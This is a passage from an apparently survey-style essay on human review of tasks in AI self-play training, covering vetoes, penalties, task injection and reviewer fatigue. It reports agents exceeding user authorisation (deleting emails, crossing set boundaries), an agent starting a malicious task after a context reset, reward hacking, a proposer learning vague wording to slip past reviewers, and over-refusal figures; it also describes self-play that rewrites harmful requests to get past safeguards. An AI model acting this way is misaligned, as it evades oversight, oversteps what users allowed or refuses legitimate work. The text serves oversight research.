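| Dropped from the solver's training only | 1 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Dropped from the proposer's training too | none | 0.5 | no signal | −0.5 |
| Reward withheld | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Penalised | −1 | 0.125 | −1.125 | −0.125 |

Some methods also divide these differences by the spread of the rewards, which changes their size but not their sign. The top row is a serious design error because the proposer learns to suggest more tasks like the knife task, even though the solver never trains on it. Dropping the task from both updates avoids this but gives the proposer no signal to change. Withholding the reward discourages the proposal no more than if the task had been too easy, and only the penalty discourages it further.

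*Skill Self-Play* uses a quality gate that withholds the reward for invalid tasks and keeps them out of the solver's training. The gate multiplies the medium-difficulty score by 1 if a task is valid and by 0 if it isn't. A valid task has the right format and passes any checks written for its type. In the tool-use experiments, the solver also attempts each task ten times, and its most common answer must match the proposer's. A proposal whose structure the software can't read earns −1. None of these checks concerns safety, so a clearly worded knife task would pass.

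The argument against penalties is that they may teach the proposer what passes review instead of what is safe. Let q be the reviewer's recall on some kind of unsuitable task, meaning the share of those tasks it catches. Let r be the reward if the task gets through and c the penalty if it doesn't. The proposer's expected reward is (1 − q)r − qc. With r and c both equal to 1, this is positive whenever recall is below 50%. At AutoRT's average of 55% it is −0.1, so the penalty barely deters the proposer. But recall varies between kinds of task. If a reviewer catches 90% of proposals to "move the knife" and 20% of proposals to "tidy the cutlery", the expected rewards are −0.8 and +0.6. Training would then favour the vaguer wording, and the robot would handle just as many knives even though fewer proposals mentioned them.

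A larger penalty discourages evasion more strongly, but it also makes false refusals more harmful. AutoRT's filter rejected a task in which a robot would move a fire extinguisher to a safety cabinet, because the extinguisher was too heavy. A proposer trained on such refusals might avoid safety equipment altogether. AutoRT doesn't show how large either effect would be, because Ahn and colleagues did not train the language model that proposed the tasks. Their figure of 55% therefore applies to a filter whose refusals had never been used to train the proposer.

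One objection to silently dropping proposals is that the proposer learns nothing, so it keeps making the same bad ones and someone has to keep refusing them. *Skill Self-Play* calls filtering by itself a "passive sieve" and gives an extreme example. An eight-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 20.7 on tool use before training and 20.8 after self-play with filtering alone, because it produced too few valid tasks to learn from. With the full system it reached 63.6. That system also uses failed proposals to improve the proposer's written guidance, but it differs from plain filtering in several other ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to this feedback.

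Giving a reason with each refusal may be a good compromise. AutoRT's filter named the rule that a task broke, and a proposer could use that explanation to revise its instructions. The proposer could still learn to suggest dangerous tasks that the rule's wording doesn't cover. An overseer could check for this by having a second reviewer judge a sample of approved tasks and never passing those judgements to the proposer. No known experiment has trained a proposer on human vetoes, so the size of the problem is unknown.

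Action vetoes can distort the reward in another way. Suppose the robot would complete the knife task in all eight attempts, but a supervisor stops four of them as unsafe. If the system records those stops as ordinary failures, the success rate falls from 1 to 0.5. The stops therefore raise the reward for proposing the task, from 0 to 1 in R-Zero and from 0 to 0.5 in Absolute Zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends separate records for a robot's own decision to abort, a safety system's intervention, a person's emergency stop and an equipment failure, because each means something different for training.

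### When an approved task becomes another task

Suppose the reviewer approves moving the knife, but the drawer is stuck and the robot pries it open with the blade. The goal hasn't changed, and the original plan was sensible, but nobody approved using the knife as a tool. If the knife ends up in the drawer, the verifier will still record a success.

Software agents often overstep in this way. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. In one example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. The figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers based the tasks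 on known failures and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. Pressure to finish can raise the rate. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests agents on security tasks, the only path to the goal sometimes crossed a boundary that the user had set. Agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

An agent can also lose track of its task. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an October 2026 OpenAI report about an agent whose context, the working record of its task, was wiped partway through. The agent took up an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them. Zava recommends reloading the task and its permissions after every reset, before the agent can use tools again.

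As a broader safeguard, Soto (2026) proposes in *When One Task Becomes Another* that the surrounding system should require fresh approval whenever the task changes materially, so that the decision isn't left to an agent trying to finish. To detect such a change, the system needs a record of what the reviewer approved. Zhang, Li and colleagues define each of their test tasks by an instruction, the conditions for completing it and the actions that fall outside it. An approval for the knife could likewise specify that the agent should move it to the drawer by the handle, stop once the drawer is closed, and not use the knife on anything.

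Agents that consulted the user before finishing went beyond their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Consulting may have helped, or more careful agents may ask more often. Too many questions would annoy people, though that seems a minor complaint at present. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, puts needless requests for permission at 1.2% and consequential steps taken without asking at 4.2%. The first figure may be low because current agents don't ask very often.

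### Practising with danger

A robot that isn't allowed to touch knives won't learn to handle them safely. AutoRT's ban on sharp objects suited an office robot gathering data, but a household robot will encounter knives whether or not it has practised with them. Repeated vetoes could therefore keep training safe but leave the agent without skill in the situations where mistakes matter most.

The reviewer can often allow a task but refuse the setting in which the robot would practise it. AutoRT's filter could approve a task, refuse it or give it to a human operator, whose demonstration could then teach the robot without letting it experiment with a real blade. A simulator lets the robot make its own mistakes. Sun and colleagues found similar refusal rates in simulation (19%) and on the real robot (18%) for the six models tested in both, when the models controlled the gripper's position. This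 supports using simulation to study whether a model recognises danger, but it doesn't show that a simulated knife slips or cuts like a real one.

A robot doesn't have to move to recognise danger, so it could learn from pictures when to leave a knife alone, though not how to carry one. Sermanet and colleagues took ordinary photographs of homes and offices and had an image model add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table or a small child beside the robot. Another model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the altered scene. They used generated images because staging real dangerous scenes was not viable.

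The choice of which data to keep from this practice also matters. *MANIGUARD* (2026) describes a simulated data collector that automatically drops any demonstration that misses its goal or breaks a safety rule at any point. This protects a robot from learning to imitate unsafe behaviour, but it removes examples of recovering from a mistake. A robot trained only on flawless knife handling may be unable to recover when the knife starts to slip. A reviewer could keep a demonstration containing a slip, label it as an example of what to avoid, and add a demonstration of a safe recovery.

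## Adding tasks that carry human values

A veto can only remove tasks from a curriculum. If the proposer never suggests a task in which the agent has to admit a mistake, vetoing other tasks won't add one. Injection can fill this gap, and it takes four forms.

Suppose someone wants a language model to practise warning people about dangerous plans, such as building a submarine at home. They could write the whole task, including the rule for marking the answers. They could show the proposer a few such tasks as examples and let it write more. They could give it a written instruction, such as "write requests from hobbyists whose plans would hurt them". Or they could collect a small reference set of requests with good answers, and reward the proposer for tasks that would train the solver in the same direction as that set.

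The later forms take less work per task but give less control. Someone who supplies a reference set, unlike someone who writes a whole task, may never read the tasks the agent practises. Researchers have tested all four forms, but mostly to make agents more skilled. There is much less evidence that injection can teach values.

### Adding whole tasks

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to arrange five blocks with a simulated robot arm. About 70,000 arrangements were possible, and the blocks never started out stacked, so the agent had trouble discovering the taller stacks on its own. A simulated partner, a program with a map of every arrangement, suggested goals in pairs. The first goal was an arrangement at the edge of what the agent had already discovered. If the agent reached it, the partner suggested a new arrangement that differed in the position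 of one block. If the agent failed at the new goal, it remembered the pair and practised it later without help. With only a few suggestions, the agent learned to build stacks of five.

A single injected task can therefore lead to a lot of practice if the agent keeps it. But the partner knew exactly which arrangements the agent had discovered, which a human reviewer would not. More injection also isn't always better. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a paper on agents that set their own goals, describes an experiment with the same method in which the share of partner-led episodes ranged from none to all, and a moderate share worked best.

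The person choosing the tasks doesn't have to be an expert. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to prepare a virtual dog for the command "move the bag to the yellow room". The workers chose practice tasks from a library of 94, watched the dog train on them and then revised their choices. The researchers analysed 160 curricula by 80 people. The dog needed less feedback to learn the final command after practising on these curricula than it did from scratch or after randomly chosen tasks.

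The workers did well partly because they favoured commands that mentioned a bag or a yellow room. However, their curricula needed more feedback than the random ones once the practice tasks were included. The workers also chose from ready-made tasks, which is easier than writing new ones, and none of the tasks involved a norm.

### Showing the proposer examples

R-Few is the most detailed test of injection in language-model self-play. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, started from R-Zero, in which the proposer works without examples. Each time the proposer wrote a question, they gave it between zero and five human-labelled examples. They drew the examples at random from a pool containing 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct, a collection gathered from the web. The solver also trained on items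 from the pool, with extra weight on them.

The table compares average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full WebInstruct collection. *SPICE* (2025) describes a self-play method in which the proposer writes questions from a large collection of documents instead of human examples.

| Training method | Outside material | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
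|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before this training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| *SPICE* | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the questions, R-Few scored slightly higher than full supervision on the larger model but 3.6 points lower on the smaller one.

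The examples also seem to have kept the curriculum from narrowing. In R-Zero, a measure of the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose again later, but mainly because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. Yu, Liang and colleagues interpret the lengthening as reward hacking. R-Few's questions became harder over time while their variety and length stayed stable.

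When the examples all came from one subject, they tended to help most on test questions in that subject, though mathematics examples helped widely. Whoever picks the examples can therefore influence what the agent becomes good at, even though the proposer writes most of the tasks.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from showing examples to the proposer. The same human questions were also used to train the solver, and the tests that removed parts of the method didn't separate these two uses. *SPICE* also did about as well without any human-written questions. Its scores come from its own report, not a rerun under the same conditions, so the small differences mean little. But the comparison suggests a proposer may mainly need material from outside the loop, whoever wrote it.

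When a proposer writes its questions from documents, choosing those documents is also a form of injection. A proposer that reads accident reports will write different questions from one that reads sales manuals. But documents probably teach facts better than conduct. A model can learn from a safety manual that a diver must not surface too fast and still help someone build an unsafe submarine.

### Giving a direction or a reference set

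AutoRT, from January 2024, included an early test of written directions. Its robot constitution had a slot for an optional human command. Ahn and colleagues placed a robot in front of five scenes and compared 75 tasks proposed under one-sentence directions, such as "collect gardening tasks", with 75 proposed without any. The share of relevant tasks rose from 28% to 61%, though almost 40% still didn't follow the direction. The share the robot could feasibly do fell from 83% to 77%, a difference of only four tasks. These figures describe the proposals before any filtering and don't measure what a robot would learn from them.

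Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, measured learning in a simulated robot arm. A person gave the arm a spoken direction, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model identified the relevant objects in the scene, and the system started the arm near one of them. In addition to its usual reward for novelty, the arm earned one reward for coming within 15 centimetres of a relevant object and another for lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

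With this direction, the arm learned to put the chosen cube in a box, a task that two undirected methods had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on tasks with the other cube. Because practice time is limited, an overseer who adds many tasks that teach caution should also check which other skills are weaker as a result.

A reference set works less directly. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) rewards tasks that would shift the solver's parameters in the same direction as the reference set would. It scores the match by the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

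If the solver had only two parameters and the reference set would move them by +3 and +4, a task that would move them by +6 and +8 would score 1, because the score depends only on direction, not size. A task that would move them by +4 and −3 would score 0, and one that would move them by −3 and −4 would score −1. The actual calculation uses all seven billion of the solver's parameters.

In the programming experiments, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw, and the proposer wrote only programming tasks. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, the new score raised the average by 1.5 points on programming tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests. The mathematics result is less certain because the gain was about as large as the typical variation between the three training runs.

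Hiding the reference set from the proposer mattered. In a separate experiment on proving theorems, each proposal's reference was the proof of a theorem in the proposer's prompt. After 75 rounds, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem they started from. Reducing the reward for similar proposals suppressed the copying. R-Few also shows its proposer human examples, but its reward formula has no term for resembling them, which may be why its questions stayed varied.

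Someone could replace the 32 mathematics problems with 32 requests and honest answers to them, though no known study has tried this. One risk is that the honest answers also share a style. If they all sound apologetic, tasks that teach the solver to apologise might score higher.

### When the lesson is a norm

All nine of R-Few's tests measure skill. Its results by subject suggest that examples about ethics would improve a model's answers to ethics questions, but a model can answer correctly and still behave badly.

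A person who injects a value-laden task has to specify what counts as success, and the system has to use that rule instead of R-Zero's majority vote. Suppose the model supplies the submarine plans in six of eight attempts and gives a warning in the other two. Under the majority vote, supplying the plans would count as correct, and training would make the warnings rarer.

The difficulty filter is a less obvious problem. R-Few trains the solver only on questions with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7, and the filter applies to human questions as well as generated ones. (The paper's text describes the limits as ranks, but its formula uses success rates.) With eight attempts, a task is kept only if three, four or five succeed. The table uses invented results to show what would happen to four injected tasks.

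| Norm | Attempts that respect it | Success rate | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that the submarine would kill its passenger | 0 of 8 | 0 | No |
| Admit to not having tested a program | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Keep a customer's address private | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | No |
| Refuse to forge a signature | 8 of 8 | 1 | No |

This filter makes sense for algebra, where a solver that gets three questions in four right can move on to harder ones. It makes less sense for privacy, because the agent in the third row still gives away the address a quarter of the time. The agent also never practises the first norm, which it needs most. The last norm looks safe, but the filter would still leave it out if drift later reduced it from eight successes to six.

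An agent that respects a norm 90% of the time has only about a 4% chance of succeeding in three to five of eight attempts, so it would almost never practise that norm.

An injected task may therefore need an exemption from the filter, but that alone doesn't ensure that the agent learns from it. R-Few's solver learns by comparing its eight attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all of them fail or all of them succeed. If the agent never respects a norm, someone has to add a demonstration to imitate, an easier version of the task, or a marking scheme that gives partial credit. Once the agent always respects the norm, the task can serve as a regular test, with practice resuming as soon as the agent fails.

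Leaving the proposer to write such tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because it gets no learnability reward for them. *CompassPlay* gives no alignment reward for them either, however well they match the reference set.

### Teaching refusal without teaching too much of it

Adding examples of good behaviour can have side effects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that notes from harmless tasks made agents less safe. They also tested agents that kept notes from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. The extra notes recorded only refusals in one version, only harmful tasks that the agent had carried out in another, and a mix of the two in a third.

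Notes on completed harmful tasks made a GPT-4o agent steadily less safe. Notes on refusals largely prevented this, even when the agent had both kinds, but it then succeeded less often on harmless tasks. The researchers attribute the decline to over-refusal, or turning down acceptable requests. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on refusals would have the same effect.

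If every injected task about submarines called for a warning, the agent could earn full marks by always giving one. A plausible remedy is to inject tasks in contrasting pairs. The submarine request could come with a request for a toy submarine that dives in a bathtub, where the agent should simply help.

Instead of relying on safety tasks written by humans, a model can generate its own. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two roles. As attacker, it rewrote harmful requests to get past its own safeguards, and as defender, it tried to respond safely. A judge model scored each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and whatever one role gained, the other lost. The system also stored cases that either role handled badly and returned to them until the scores improved.

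This design avoids part of the difficulty-filter problem. The system keeps requests that the model always handles badly, and the five-point scale allows a less harmful response to score higher even when none is fully safe. However, the system drops requests once the model handles them well enough, so an overseer would still need to check for later lapses.

Six kinds of attack succeeded between 39% and 95% of the time on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model before training, and none succeeded more than 3% of the time afterwards. In a test of over-refusal, the trained model refused 25.3% of safe requests, compared with 29.6% to 36.2% under four other defences. Wang and colleagues don't give the rate for the undefended model, so it isn't clear how many of these refusals the training caused. The model's score also fell from 75.0 to 71.4 on one mathematics test and from 84.8 to 78.0 on one programming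 test.

Self-play can produce far more attacks than a person could write, and it adapts them as the defender improves. But people still chose the values, since the training began with 5,000 harmful goals from existing safety collections and the judge followed written rules on prohibited uses. The method is therefore best suited to norms that someone has already written down with examples. For a norm that no collection covers, such as telling a user that a program is untested, a person would have to write the first examples, and self-play could then generate more.

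### Whose values the tasks carry

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to divide this responsibility between designers and users. It defines a purpose as what a designer or user wants from a robot, whatever room or objects the robot encounters. Designers build in some purposes as "needs", such as keeping the battery charged and respecting ethical limits. The robot learns others from its users as "missions", such as sorting fruit into containers. An ethical need can take priority over the rest.

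The framework lets designers set limits within which users can direct the robot. It doesn't settle whose values should count when people disagree, and Baldassarre and colleagues explicitly leave the wider problem of aligning AI with human values outside its scope.

They also describe an imaginary robot whose user asks it to visit people during the day. The robot also visits a sleeping person at night, because nothing in the request discourages this. The user then adds a rule that penalizes night visits by 10 points. If the robot visits at night and recharges its battery on the same trip, which earns 1 point, its total is −9.

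People often leave out what they take for granted, so an overseer may discover a missing norm only after the agent has broken it. The penalty can also be too small. If the user had set it at 0.5, the reward for recharging would have outweighed it and the trip would have earned 0.5 points. A higher priority doesn't completely solve this, because in the example it multiplies a purpose's value, and a large enough reward elsewhere could still exceed the result. A veto is a better way to enforce a limit that the robot must never break.

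The sleeping person had no say in either instruction. A household robot's owner might add tasks that teach it to listen at doors or keep guests away from the fridge, and the guests' interests would count only if the designer had included them. In R-Few, the researchers chose to shape the model's curriculum with questions sampled from the web, and the people who wrote those questions had no part in that choice. An injected task should therefore go through the same review as one from the proposer, preferably by someone other than the person who added it.

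## What human reviewers miss

A reviewer can let an unsuitable task through for four reasons. There may be too many tasks to read. The reviewer may have stopped paying attention, or may read carefully but not understand the task well enough to see the problem. Even a reviewer who understands the task may be unable to foresee how practising it will change the agent. These problems have different remedies. Hiring more reviewers, for example, reduces each person's workload but doesn't help anyone predict the effects of training.

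Almost all the evidence comes from people supervising agents in use, by approving their actions or checking their finished work. None of the studies in this section asked people to review tasks that an agent would train on, so the figures below don't estimate what share of the bad tasks in a training curriculum reviewers would catch.

### The size of the pile

A training run that proposes 512 tasks per step for 100 steps produces 51,200 tasks. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 427 hours to read them all, or almost 11 working weeks.

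Real reviewers can be much faster or slower than that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took about 8 seconds per action, but approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. At that pace, reviewing the training run would take 112 hours. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people took nearly four minutes to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly, and still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. At that pace, reviewing the run would take more than 3,200 hours.

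Reading a sample takes much less time than reading every task. A 5% sample contains 2,560 tasks and takes about 21 hours to read at 30 seconds each. If 1% of all the tasks, or 512, are unsuitable, the sample would contain about 26 of them. Even a perfect reviewer could veto only those, so about 486 would go into training. A sample can therefore give a rough idea of how common bad tasks are, but it keeps few of them out unless someone acts on the findings, for example by pausing the run and searching the pool for similar tasks.

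A summary covers every task but leaves out details. Grunde-McLaughlin's team tested three kinds of summary on 12 employees of a technology company, who judged finished web tasks. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, and people spent the most time on wrong answers when they had the list, so the format may not explain the whole difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A summary of 512 training tasks would have to leave out even more, and could accurately describe them as "mostly kitchen tidying" without mentioning that one involves a knife.

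### Approval as a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests.

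That approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 and one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second would catch only about one of the dangerous commands. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

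Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who had already seen 50 requests may have been faster and less careful workers from the start. Still, 13.6% is so low for an obviously dangerous command that inattention probably explains much of the result.

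Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may pay more attention to plans because plans come up less often. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject one simply because they want a different design, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

Many users get rid of approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands automatically, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Asking for too many approvals can therefore result in less review than asking for a few.

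Sometimes people approve an action because they like it. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling, so most were able to refuse, and many probably thought the phone call was a good idea. If the phone call is excluded, the share of unrequested actions they blocked rises from 60% to 68%. Recall depends on who decides what counts as unsuitable, and a reviewer may reasonably disagree with the researcher.

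### Plans that look right

People can also read a plan carefully and still misjudge it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants could edit the plan, correct the actions, do both or do neither, depending on their group. The table covers only the 63 people who could do neither.

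| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was good. In the clearest case, the currency plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so one transaction never happened.

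The credit card plan is less damning, because it usually worked despite its flaw. The Japan plan was fine, but the assistant usually went on to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have caught by reading the plan.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task from 0% to 10%, but lowered it from 95% to 75% on the alarm task, where the original plan had been good. Editing also increased their mental effort. The plans came from GPT-3.5, an old model. Current agents write better plans, though the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

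Programming expertise helps reviewers fix hidden defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the tests provided but contained a hidden defect. The participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

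In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet many seem to have treated a pass as enough. A reviewer of training tasks could make the same mistake with an automatic validity check such as Absolute Zero's.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Having to think through each task may have helped AutoRT's operators in a similar way.

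### Effects that appear only after training

A dangerous command is already dangerous when the reviewer reads it, but a training task can be harmless in itself and still make the agent worse, as ordinary programming exercises did for the models that Shao and colleagues tested. To know what one task contributed, a reviewer would have to compare the agent with a copy trained on everything except that task. In practice, the effect shows up many steps later, mixed with the effects of the other 511 tasks in the batch. Reviewers therefore never find out which approvals were mistakes and can't learn from them.

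People can sometimes predict which tasks will teach a skill. Online workers did this when they trained a virtual dog for Peng and colleagues, but they had one command in mind, watched the dog train and could revise their choices. A reviewer with 30 seconds per task has none of these advantages. No known study has measured how well people foresee side effects of training, such as a loss of caution.

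### When oversight wears people down

Reviewing an agent may also make people worse at reviewing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI systems weakens the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. Their paper contains no new experiment. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

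One of the cited studies found that experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Others found that people preferred flattering models and gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their beliefs or actions had drifted away from reality.

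This research is stronger evidence that people rely on AI too much than that they lose the ability to oversee it. Some of it studied people writing essays rather than supervising AI, and some found that people prefer flattery, which doesn't show that they have lost a skill. Anthropic's testers did get worse within a session, but that could be ordinary tiredness that goes away after a night's sleep. To show lasting damage, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months.

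Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can arise without anyone intending it. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. Tired reviewers approve plans that sound fluent and confident, so training on those approvals produces more such plans, which are easier to approve without thinking.

The loop would be especially harmful in a curriculum that penalises the proposer for vetoed tasks. When the reward and the penalty are equal, the penalty stops deterring the proposer once the reviewer's recall drops below 50%. If recall fell from 60% to 40% over an afternoon, the proposer would therefore gain an incentive to propose tasks that should be vetoed, though no known experiment has demonstrated this.

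One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

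Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining many measures, including breaks, task rotation, regular practice without AI, and separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. These are sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how much they would improve the review of agents. Researchers have come closer to testing four other remedies.

A system can send reviewers only the proposals most likely to matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

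Yan tested a lighter review load with a second group of 44 people. A model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the reviewers, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. These reviewers blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything. The result gives no sign that a lighter load makes people more careful, though the session was short, so fatigue may not have had time to matter.

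A third group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action. It isn't clear why, but an overseer with a firm limit in mind should set it as "never". Sorting training tasks this way is also less reliable because a task with a harmful effect may not look risky.

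In batch review, a reviewer can look at a group of related tasks together instead of one at a time. This suits a curriculum because some problems don't show up in a single task. For example, one request to tidy the cutlery looks harmless, but 60 in a batch of 512 suggest that the proposer has found a loophole.

The timing of a review can affect which errors people catch. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary agent with one that let people take part in each step. The 16 participants detected errors that a review of the finished work would have missed. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, warn that when people approve only the finished outcome, flaws can reach shared systems before anyone checks them. A reviewer should therefore see a training batch before the agent trains on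 it.

**Planted test items.** *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what reviewers detect, how well they intervene and how much time and effort it takes, not just whether an approval button exists. One way to measure detection is to mix in tasks known to be unsuitable, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. If a reviewer gets 20 canaries among a day's 1,000 tasks and refuses 11, the estimated recall is 55%. With so few canaries, the true figure could plausibly be between about a third and three-quarters, so the overseer would need to combine results over several days.

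Bad tasks planted to test reviewers have to be as subtle as real ones. The system also has to remove them afterwards, or the agent will train on every one that the reviewer misses. Reviewers may object to being monitored, particularly if managers use the results to judge their performance.

Telling reviewers what they missed might also improve their work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain the gain. The effect of a reminder may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Judging by these small samples, a yearly training course seems unlikely to keep reviewers alert.

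An explanation can persuade people without helping them judge the answer. After testing their three summaries, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to evidence. They compared it with the original display in a test with 12 new participants. Participants recognised wrong answers faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have reassured them, including when the agent had wrongly marked a requirement as met.

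A better explanation would give the reviewer something to check. Participants valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, so that its reasoning doesn't anchor theirs, though people may like such systems less. In the bread knife example, the reviewer might write down what could go wrong before reading that the robot's plan assumes an empty kitchen and a drawer out of a child's reach. The reviewer can easily check both assumptions, whereas a paragraph on why the plan is safe would mostly encourage them to agree.

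## Handing the review to a machine

Training runs produce more tasks than people can read, and people tire as they read them, so developers increasingly have another program do the reviewing. They may describe this as reducing human involvement, but that phrase also covers removing a review entirely, so that nothing judges the task before the agent trains on it. In a delegated review, a machine still judges the task, using a standard that came from people.

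Suppose a person reviews every training task a household robot proposes. She then removes review for tasks about wiping tables and delegates review of tasks about kitchen tools to a classifier trained on her past vetoes. Both changes leave her with fewer proposals to read, but a bad wiping task now goes straight into training, while a bad kitchen-tool task gets there only if the classifier misses it.

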